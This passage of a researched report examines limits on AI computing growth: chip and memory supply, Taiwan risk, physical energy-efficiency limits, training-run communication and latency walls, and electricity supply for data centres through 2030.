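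CNAS argues that chips became the tightest limit on new computing power in 2026, after two years in which electricity was most often the limit. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also said that chips are the limit "right now", and C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, has said the bottleneck is his company's wafers. Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips, reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and did not get it. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million, reportedly because of a shortage of packaging. Customers have booked TSMC's most advanced production lines, for 2-nanometre chips, through 2028.

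Some of these sources have an interest in reporting a shortage. A chip maker can charge more when buyers expect one, and CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China. But buyers and sellers agree that chips are short, and rental prices support them.

There is also evidence that supply is catching up. Wei told investors in April 2026 that supply could meet demand in 2027. The total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Chip makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, but they are now spending heavily. The analyst Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of the big technology companies' $600 billion in capital spending is for later years, so some of its effect on supply has yet to appear.

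Both can be right, because a queue can persist while output grows quickly. In November 2025, Wei said demand was about three times what TSMC could produce. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about 14 months to triple. The real gap may be smaller, since customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need. They did so after the COVID-19 pandemic, and chip makers who believed them were left with idle factories. Wei has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether the demand from AI is real, and his caution is one reason for the queue.

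Chip supply limits how much computing power AI companies have today, but the available evidence suggests a delay of a year or two rather than a halt. Memory is the most likely cause of a longer delay, because its makers have the least spare production left to convert.

### The dependence on Taiwan

All of these growth rates depend on TSMC continuing to operate, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. A war, blockade or severe earthquake there could stop nearly all production of advanced AI chips at once. South Korean memory would then be of little use, because TSMC also does the packaging. Huawei's AI chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain, but they made up only about 6 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2025.

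If chip production stopped at the start of 2027, AI research would continue on the chips already in data centres, but the world's total would stay at about 53 million H100 equivalents. Developers could then run larger experiments only by taking chips from other uses. If sales instead keep rising 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach 136 million by the end of 2027.

TSMC is building factories in the United States, Japan and Germany, which will slowly reduce this risk. Its first factory in Arizona already makes 4-nanometre chips, and it plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment. By May 2026, customers had booked all the output of the fourth factory before construction began.

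## How far can computing hardware improve before physics stops it?

With enough money and time, chip makers can build more factories, but they cannot change how much energy it takes to erase a bit or how fast a signal travels. Physics limits how much calculation a joule of energy can pay for, and how many chips can usefully work on one job. (A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second.)

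Manufacturing difficulties usually stop progress well before physics does. The chip industry's 2022 roadmap projects that the spacing between neighbouring transistors will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) uses 2.5 nanometres as the smallest spacing that might be possible. If chips stop improving in the 2030s, the cause may be the difficulty of making them.

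### The energy cost of one operation

Dividing a chip's speed by its power gives the number of operations it performs per joule. Nvidia's H100 performs 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP per second at 700 watts:

(9.89 × 10^14) / 700 ≈ 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

Each FLOP therefore takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. Meta's MTIA chip performs up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At 40 per cent a year, efficiency doubles about every two years. Epoch AI gave roughly the same rate in 2026.

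Some sources of past improvement will run out. Epoch AI found that the raw number of operations per second grew by only about 20 per cent a year. Further gains came from circuits built for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and from using less precise numbers. The energy needed to multiply two numbers rises roughly with the square of their length in bits, so going from 16 bits to 4 cuts that energy by a factor of about 16 but leaves little room for further reductions in length.

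### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is

(1.38 × 10^-23) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

An H100 uses about 250 million times as much energy for each FLOP as the physical minimum for erasing one bit. Chips have less room to improve than that, because a FLOP erases more than one bit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers turns 32 bits of input into 16 bits of output, so it erases at least 16 bits. If intermediate steps bring the total to 20, the minimum for the whole operation is about 5.7 × 10^-20 joules, and an H100 uses about 12 million times that.

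Real circuits erase far more bits than that. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Typically, about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle. If a transistor erases one bit each time it switches, the H100 uses about 17,000 times Landauer's minimum energy per erasure, including the energy used by its wires and memory. The rest of the 12-million-fold gap comes from erasing many more bits than the calculation requires.

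Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation calls a rough note, assumes 10 bit erasures for each 8-bit operation. That gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips had reached about 10^13 by March 2025, which left room for a roughly three-million-fold improvement. At 40 per cent a year, that improvement would take more than 40 years.

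This ceiling applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, and could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit implies. No reversible computer competes with ordinary AI chips, and very few researchers work on them.

### How much better ordinary transistors could get

Chips may reach the limits of CMOS, the standard technology for digital circuits, long before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimated the limits of CMOS by adding up the energy that even an extremely efficient chip would lose in its transistors and wires. They found that leakage, the current that escapes when nothing is switching, was small enough to ignore.

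A transistor that stores bits reliably needs much more energy than Landauer's minimum. Ho and colleagues assume between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, and between 30 and 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation. The wires use energy in proportion to their length and to the square of the voltage. Cutting the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce the wires' energy use 49-fold, but at very low voltages a transistor's "on" and "off" states become hard to tell apart.

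Drawing random values from these ranges thousands of times gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing by 16 to convert to 16-bit operations gives 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction.

| Room for improvement over the H100 | Years at 40% a year | Year reached, counting from 2023 |
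|---|---|---|
| 41-fold (one standard deviation low) | 11 | 2034 |
| 207-fold (central estimate) | 16 | 2039 |
| About 1,000-fold (one standard deviation high) | 21 | 2044 |

Seven years of improvement at this rate would make chips about ten times as efficient as the H100 by 2030. Even the low estimate leaves room for another fourfold gain after that. Forethought also says that chips could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, but that figure comes from the same calculation, so it isn't independent support.

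The estimate excludes reversible, analogue and optical computing, and chips that calculate inside their memory. Any of these might exceed the estimate, though none is likely to replace ordinary chips within a few years.

The efficiency limit also determines how cheap computing can become. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years took about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became free, the total would fall about elevenfold, from $33,000 to $3,000. Any further saving would require cheaper electricity or more operations per joule.

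### What the brain shows

The brain runs on 20 watts. If it performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central estimate, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 35 times as many as an H100. That is about a sixth of what Ho and colleagues think ordinary transistors could achieve. At Carlsmith's low estimate of 10^13 FLOP per second, the H100 is more efficient than the brain.

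Much higher estimates of the brain's computing would put it close to the physical limits on energy efficiency. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. If the brain performed 10^21 FLOP per second, the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' range, it could make only about seven erasures per FLOP and would have to be almost perfectly efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, says he expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limits, because they use complicated machinery to send a single bit. This is a reason to doubt the highest estimates, but it doesn't rule them out, because a computer may need many more operations to simulate a synapse than the synapse itself performs.

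Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit of energy efficiency. He thinks a reliable bit needs about 50 times Landauer's minimum, and that sending signals along wires unavoidably uses energy. By his estimate, the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt and its synapses need about the same, compared with the 10 watts he thinks the brain uses. If he is right, computers will match the brain's efficiency only near the end of progress in conventional chips.

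*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that these are engineering limits. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit. Moving a bit also has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell estimates that a synapse-like analogue multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, whereas the minimum for a digital one is below 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which do lose this energy. With that qualification, the two sides disagree much less about physics than about how soon anyone could build an unconventional computer.

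AGI may not need to be as efficient as the brain. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that about 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network on a megawatt, if anyone knew the right algorithms. Each copy would use a kilowatt, which costs 10 cents an hour at the electricity price above, far below Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' limit of $25 an hour.

### Why large training runs become inefficient

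Training has another limit, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Developers can give each group of chips different text, put different layers of the model on different chips, or divide the arithmetic within a layer among chips. Some models also have specialised parts, called experts, which can sit on separate chips. Large runs combine several of these methods. Falcon-180B's developers, for example, split its training 64 ways by text, 8 ways by layer and 8 ways within layers, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

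Dividing the work into smaller pieces makes each chip less efficient. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory. If d halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the data only falls to a quarter. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic once d falls below about 900, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle part of the time.

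Larger training runs force developers to give each chip less work per training step. Under the widely used Chinchilla scaling law, a model with twice as many parameters should train on twice as much text, which takes four times the compute. To finish in the same time, a developer needs four times as many chips. But if each step covers the same amount of text as before, it requires only twice as much arithmetic, so each chip does half as much work per step.

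Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, simulated three-month training runs and searched for the best way to divide the work among chips. For ordinary models on H100s, efficiency falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain once the run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The threshold for the older A100 is higher, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because Nvidia increased the H100's calculating speed more than the speed of its links and memory.

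Beyond this point, larger runs are possible but increasingly wasteful. When link speed is the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A run ten times larger would then need about 22 to 32 times as many chips to finish in the same time. Their simulation assumes that chips never fail, so real runs would probably do somewhat worse.

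### The latency wall

The latency wall limits how many training steps fit into a run, however many chips a developer has. Before a step can finish, data has to pass through every layer of the model in order and then back again. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through an example with 120 layers, two matrix multiplications in each layer and a delay of at least 9 microseconds for each multiplication. One step then takes at least

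2 × 2 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds.

About 1.8 billion such steps fit into three months. If each step processes a batch of 4 million tokens, the model can train on at most about 7 × 10^15 tokens. Under the Chinchilla law, a model should train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model that can finish has nearly 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train. With these methods and this delay, no number of chips could complete a larger run in three months.

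The delay is hard to reduce. Epoch AI found that since 2017 it has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction may be the most achievable without a radically different technology. Because the wall is inversely proportional to the square of the delay, that reduction would raise it a hundredfold.

### Why runs longer than about nine months do not pay

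A developer could get around these limits by training for longer. But a long run has to start early, with older chips and algorithms. Suppose a developer must release a model on a fixed date, and hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. The value of a run lasting d years is proportional to

d × e^(−g × d),

which is highest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the performance of hardware per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

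Running slightly longer than the ideal length does little harm. By this formula, a 12-month run achieves only about 6 per cent less than a run of ideal length, while an 18-month run achieves about 30 per cent less. Faster progress in algorithms would make long runs less attractive.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tested the theory on 95 past runs and found that developers do not plan this way. Their chips were on average two and a half years out of date, and researchers said progress was too unpredictable to plan around. Still, the longest run took only six months, well within the nine-month limit. In a reply, an Epoch AI staff member agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and customers they lose by releasing late, but still expected runs to last about a year at most. This limit is commercial, so a developer with no close rivals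 could ignore it.

If training times keep growing about 1.4-fold a year, Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If training compute has been growing fourfold a year, its growth would slow to about 2.9-fold a year once training times stop growing. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, if they can get them.

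### Whether these limits bind before 2030

Faster links and better training methods solve different parts of the problem. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model for planning AI infrastructure, treats two limits separately: how much data a network's layout can carry and how much communication a training method requires. Nvidia has already improved the links by joining 72 chips at high speed in its newer racks, compared with 8 in the H100 systems that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated.

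Larger batches would help even more, because each step would contain more work to share. Doubling the batch while leaving the number of layers unchanged roughly quadruples the size of the largest possible run. But each step uses its text to estimate how to adjust the model, and beyond a "critical batch size" more text barely improves the estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this size grows slowly, whereas a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in training text allows a batch nearly nine times larger. Growth at that rate would keep runs efficient up to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

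The table shows when three-month training runs would reach each limit if training compute grew fourfold a year, or 2.5-fold a year as chip sales have recently. Both projections start from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025.

| Limit for a three-month run | FLOP | Fourfold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency falls: H100s, ordinary links | 2 × 10^28 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Efficiency falls: H100s, fast links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 2030 | 2032 |
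| Efficiency falls: H100s, ordinary links, larger batches | 3 × 10^30 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Latency wall: current delays and batches | 2 × 10^31 | 2033 | 2037 |

Only the first limit falls clearly before 2030, and developers have several ways to avoid it, including training for longer. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration. Even with H100s and ordinary links, extending a run from three months to nine raises the limit from 2 × 10^28 to about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, close to the 2 × 10^29 that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. All these thresholds could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because small errors in the assumptions have large effects.

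Developers will probably run out of money before they reach the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a training run of 10^30 FLOP, a twentieth of the wall, would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. The wall could still delay AGI if AGI needs far more training compute than that. With current methods, no company could finish a run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the size to which Cotra gave the most weight, in three months, however many chips it owned.

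These communication limits apply only within a single training run. A company can use ten million chips to run thousands of separate experiments, or millions of copies of a finished model, without connecting all the chips closely. If research speed or the number of working copies determines when AGI arrives, the latency wall matters much less than the supply of chips and the electricity to run them.

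## Is there enough electricity?

The electricity an AI data centre needs depends almost entirely on how many chips it has and how much power each one draws, although the chips themselves use less than half of it.

### From chips to gigawatts

Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts. Networking, cooling and other equipment in the server roughly double that, and the building adds another 10 to 30 per cent. These figures come from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the American electricity industry. Each H100 therefore needs

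700 × 2 × (1.1 to 1.3) ≈ 1,540 to 1,820 watts.

EPRI uses a round figure of 1,500 watts. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre fits it well, with 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a GW). At the same rate, the 20 million H100 equivalents that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025 would need 30 GW, which is also Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI capacity at that time. (The two estimates probably share much of their data, so the match is only a check on the arithmetic.)

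Newer chips draw more power but do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that 10 GW could run 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each would need about 2.7 kilowatts, nearly twice as much as an H100, but together they would match the computing power of about 10 million H100s. Matching a million H100s would therefore take about 1 GW with GB200s, compared with 1.5 GW for the H100s themselves.

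Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. By the same arithmetic, finishing it in about six months would take 20 million H100 equivalents, which would draw 20 GW if the chips were GB200s. If chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year for four years, the power needed falls to about 5 GW.

### The largest training run in 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run in 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 GW. They started from about 0.1 GW in early 2025 and, as in their account of past growth, divided the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and in the length of runs. They assumed that training compute would keep growing about 4.2-fold a year and that hardware would become 33 to 52 per cent more efficient each year. The higher figure includes a one-off doubling from training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. They expected runs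 to lengthen by only 10 to 20 per cent a year, more slowly than before. The least and most favourable combinations give

4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9 and 4.2 / (1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3.

Also allowing for uncertainty about compute growth gives a range of 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold growth in power a year, with a central estimate of 2.6-fold. At these rates, 0.1 GW grows to between 4 and 16 GW in four and three-quarter years, or to about 9 GW at the central rate. Even the low end is nearly 200 times the estimated 22 MW that GPT-4's training run drew in 2022.

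The forecast describes how much power developers will want if the trend continues. EPRI and Epoch AI did not model whether anyone could supply that power, and they thought the upper end was less likely to be achieved. They also warned that the three growth rates affect each other. A company that cannot train for longer may accept slower growth in compute instead of building a larger cluster, and more efficient chips may lead it to do more computing rather than use less power.

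So far, the largest sites have grown at about the forecast rate. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. But a developer may not use all of a large site for one training run.

### The total for all data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It expects them to use 950 in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. These figures, which include data centres that do no AI work, are equivalent to an average draw of 55 GW in 2025 and 108 GW in 2030.

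The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity that year, and projects that consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple by 2030. Our World in Data notes that these would then use about as much as all other data centres combined. That implies that AI data centres used about 160 terawatt-hours in 2025 and would use about 475 in 2030, or averages of 18 and 54 GW. Data centres rarely run at full capacity. If they use 70 per cent of their capacity on average, as EPRI assumes in one of its estimates, AI data centres would need about 77 GW of capacity in 2030.

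EPRI and Epoch AI projected 60 to 140 GW worldwide in 2030, half of it in the United States. They assumed 10 GW for 2025, and even their fastest path would not have reached 30 GW until about the start of 2027. A later Epoch AI estimate puts the total at 30 GW a year earlier. Different counting methods may explain part of the gap, but the projections look more likely to be too low than too high.

AI companies forecast even higher demand. In a document urging the government to speed up energy projects, Anthropic expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) projects that all data centres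 will use 9 to 17 per cent of American electricity in 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent now.

| Source | What it covers | Year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI (2025) | Largest training run | 2030 | 4 to 16 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI (2025) | AI, worldwide | 2030 | 60 to 140 GW |
| IEA | AI, worldwide | 2030 | About 77 GW (converted from energy) |
| Anthropic | AI, United States | 2028 | At least 50 GW |
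| Ostrovsky | AI, United States | 2030 | Up to 100 GW |
| EPRI (2026) | All data centres, United States | 2030 | 45 to 85 GW on average (converted from shares of today's total) |

A single training run uses a small part of any of these totals. Developers may well secure 9 GW for one run and still lack enough power to run experiments and serve customers.

### Spreading a run over several sites

Few places can supply even 5 GW to one customer. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 GW, and the highest-voltage lines in the country carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A developer can avoid this limit by building smaller data centres in different places and training one model across all of them.

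Epoch AI worked through a 10 GW example with 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable would connect them. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its share of each batch of text. The sites would then exchange the adjustments they had calculated to keep the copies identical.

Distance between sites would slow training very little. For example, a model with 72 trillion parameters might train for 100 days in about 1.8 million steps, each with 4.8 seconds of calculation. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the cable, and with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, each full exchange of data between sites would take about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during these exchanges, the run would take only five days longer. The network would cost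 about $410 million, compared with some $240 billion for the buildings and computers.

This run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training run. Google has already trained its Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has trained a much smaller model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. The practical disadvantages are more connections that can fail, more permits to obtain and less freedom to switch to a training method that needs more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to fill their largest sites first and to spread runs out mainly when they need more than about 10 GW.

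Spreading a run out makes local limits much less important, but it doesn't create any electricity. The spare capacity in the example exists because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest. One of the plants, Rock Springs in Maryland, each year produces only 2 per cent of what it could. On the hottest afternoons, the grid needs that plant, so a data centre next door would have to cut its power use or find another supply.

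### What a site has to wait for

A data centre that runs on grid power needs power plants to generate the electricity, lines to carry it, transformers to change its voltage and a connection to the site. Each of these can have its own queue, so a site next to a power plant can still wait years to be connected.

American grid operators already expect to run short of generating capacity. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, forecasts that it will not have enough power to meet peak demand in summer 2028, according to Works in Progress. In 2025, PJM, the country's largest grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity to cover the demand it projected. MISO, whose grid runs from Louisiana to Minnesota, has warned of growing risks unless companies build more plants.

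The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six bottlenecks in building data centres. Four concern electricity: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The other two, memory and advanced packaging, are in chip production. A data centre can be ready in two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, but the wider energy system takes longer to build.

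A queue delays a data centre only if the wait is longer than construction. The table shows what happens if a developer joins each queue on the day it starts building a data centre that takes 30 months to complete. The turbine waiting times come from Epoch AI.

| Source of power | Wait | Delay after the building is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Small, simple gas turbines | 18 to 24 months | None |
| Large, efficient gas turbines | 36 to 48 months | 6 to 18 months |
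| Grid connection of 200 MW or more | Over 55 months | Over 25 months |

A company that relied on the grid would be more than two years late, but one with small turbines would be on time. This is why so many developers generate their own power first and connect to the grid later, as at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. But whether a developer can still get turbines at the lead times in the table depends on how many others are ordering them.

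Utilities also have reasons to be slow. A new transmission line lasts for decades, and if an AI company goes bankrupt or demand falls, the utility or its other customers may have to pay for the line. Utilities can replace several smaller data centres in different regions with new customers more easily than they can replace one very large site.

Permits add further delays. Most data centres have backup diesel generators, but the Clean Air Act imposes strict permitting on sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that a gigawatt of diesel generators might reach that limit within hours, so they cannot serve as a regular supply. Gas turbines have fewer problems, but xAI reportedly installed some in Memphis without pollution controls. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, then spiked in nearby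 neighbourhoods.

Local opposition is often about electricity bills. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. The evidence on household bills is less clear. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. Large new customers can lower everyone's bills by sharing the cost of existing lines, or raise them by making the utility build new ones.

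### What the reports of cancelled projects measure

In March 2026, Fortune reported, using figures from the energy analysts Wood Mackenzie, that American data centre development was slowing because of the grid. *'A bend in the trajectory'* (Munis, 2026) reports that developers added 25 GW of projects to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before.

That fall measures new plans, not construction. The total, including earlier plans, still grew by 159 per cent over the year, to 241 GW. Only a third of that, about 80 GW, was under active development. Ben Hertz-Shargel, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, expects many of the other projects never to happen. He blames a shortage of grid and generating capacity, but also says that companies have begun to concentrate on the projects they already have.

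Cancellations are a poor measure of lost computing power, because a developer can apply for power in several places and build in only one. The total power requested therefore overstates how much developers intend to build. EPRI's low scenario for 2030 assumes that companies finish most of the data centres now under construction and only a quarter of those in advanced planning. Even then, data centres would use 9 per cent of American electricity, about twice their present share.

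Progress at individual sites is better evidence of delay. OpenAI planned 1.2 GW at Abilene for 2026. According to Epoch AI, 0.3 GW was operating there by April, and six other Stargate sites in the United States were under construction. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site, has cut another Texas project from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Neither case shows by itself that electricity was the cause, since slow construction, late chip deliveries and changes of plan can have the same effect.

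### How much more developers could pay

The strongest reason to expect developers to find enough electricity is that it makes up a small share of their costs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, using a gigawatt for a year costs about $880 million.

Epoch AI estimates that the 1.2 GW Abilene site will cost $32 billion to build and equip, or about $27 billion per gigawatt. If the owner spreads this evenly over five years, the cost is about $5.3 billion a year, and electricity makes up 14 per cent of the total. (Buildings last longer than chips, so this somewhat overstates the yearly cost of the site.)

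| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity for a year | Total cost for a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $0.9 billion | $6.2 billion | |
| 20 cents | $1.8 billion | $7.1 billion | 14% |
| 30 cents | $2.6 billion | $8.0 billion | 28% |
| 45 cents | $3.9 billion | $9.3 billion | 49% |

An AI company would pay even more to avoid a delay. If a fully equipped site stands idle for a year, the owner loses a year of the site's useful life, worth about $5.3 billion, or 61 cents for every kilowatt-hour the site would have used. Temporary power that costs up to 61 cents more per kilowatt-hour would therefore be cheaper than waiting, even before counting lost customers.

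Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably manage to expand its power supply. National electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have hardly risen since the early 2000s, so the long period without growth in generation need not mean that the country can't build more. Utilities had little reason to build when demand was flat.

### Power that does not depend on a new grid connection

Natural gas is the main alternative to grid power for now. xAI opened a 140 MW data centre in Memphis in 122 days by bringing in gas turbines, after others had told it to expect two years. But in October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. A site of that size needs a large gas pipeline and spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

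Solar panels avoid the queue for turbines. In a sunny place they might produce 20 per cent of their maximum output on average, so a steady gigawatt takes 5 GW of panels. Batteries for 16 hours without useful sun would have to hold 16 gigawatt-hours. If panels cost $1 a watt to install and batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour, the total is

(5 × 10^9 × $1) + (16 × 10^6 × $200) = $8.2 billion.

That is less than a third of the cost of the data centre, and the panels would outlast several generations of chips. Over 20 years, the electricity would cost about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, before interest and replacement batteries. But the panels would cover roughly 100 square kilometres, and a few cloudy days would drain the batteries. Most such sites would keep some gas turbines or a grid connection for bad weather, though smaller ones than they would need without the panels.

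Flexible demand could free up more power than any of these. Grids have a lot of unused capacity outside peak hours. Norris and colleagues calculated in 2025 that American grids could supply another 76 GW if new data centres reduced their use at critical times. The reductions would total only 0.25 per cent of the data centres' yearly consumption, equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours. For a gigawatt site that costs $6.2 billion a year, that is about $16 million of lost time.

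Data centres have been slow to do this despite the low cost. A training run has to be able to stop and restart without losing work, and a sudden change in load can itself destabilise a grid. Utilities also have to trust that the customer will cut back when told to, and people using a model expect answers even on hot afternoons. Spare generation doesn't help if the lines to a site are full. Even so, 76 GW is close to the IEA's implied total for all the world's AI in 2030, and a fraction of it would make a large difference.

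Google and SpaceX, among others, have proposed putting data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and they wouldn't need a grid connection. About 3 square kilometres of panels at 25 per cent efficiency would supply a gigawatt. Getting rid of the heat is harder, because there is no air or water to carry it away. At 60°C, a flat radiator that emits from both sides loses about 1,400 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt data centre would need a radiator of at least 0.7 square kilometres. If the whole data centre weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt, launching it at $1,000 a kilogram would cost $20 billion, more than twice as much as the solar panels and batteries for one on the ground. Orbital data centres are unlikely to relieve a shortage before 2030.

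### Why money cannot shorten every queue

A company that pays more for a turbine may get it sooner, but another buyer then waits longer. If factories can make 50 GW of turbines a year and customers want 70, higher bids affect who gets them, but the total stays at 50 until manufacturers expand. Dean Ball makes a version of this point in Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*. He describes severe shortages of transmission lines, transformers and turbines, and doubts they will fully end in the next few years. He proposes flexible demand as a way to get more from the existing grid.

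High bids still help AI companies as a group, because utilities, factories and other countries want the same equipment, and some of them will give up or wait when prices rise. As with memory chips, the gain lasts only until AI has taken most of the supply. Taking electrical equipment from utilities also carries a political risk that taking memory from phone makers does not, because voters notice blackouts.

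Money also has little effect on steps that need other people's consent. A developer can hire more engineers to speed up its application, but the grid operator still has to study how each large new load affects the rest of the grid, and neighbours can challenge a power line in court. Epoch AI's estimate that power shortages will delay American data centres by months rather than years is reasonable for a company that can get turbines, but less convincing for the whole industry if every company relies on them.

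### Is power or chip supply the tighter limit?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. CNAS, by contrast, thinks chips became a tighter limit than electricity in 2026.

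The high rental price of H100s shows that running chips are scarce, but a shortage of either chips or places to plug them in would raise the price. Large stocks of unused chips would suggest that power is the limit, while empty data centers with electricity would suggest that chips are.

Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's computing power allow a rough estimate of how many chips were unused. If OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 were 10 to 15 per cent of all those running in data centres, then 11 to 17 million were running and the other 3 to 9 million sold were not in use. If sales were growing 2.5-fold a year, about 4.4 million had been sold in the last three months of 2025, so ordinary delivery and installation could account for much or all of the gap. If 9 million were unused, several million would remain unexplained. Some of those may have been retired or waiting for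 power, but there is no clear sign of a huge stockpile.

The balance could soon change. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, the power needed for each year's new chips will grow about 1.8-fold annually. The table starts in 2026, when this trend implies sales of 33 million H100 equivalents, and assumes that each needs 1 kilowatt.

| Year | New chips (millions of H100 equivalents) | Kilowatts each | New power needed |
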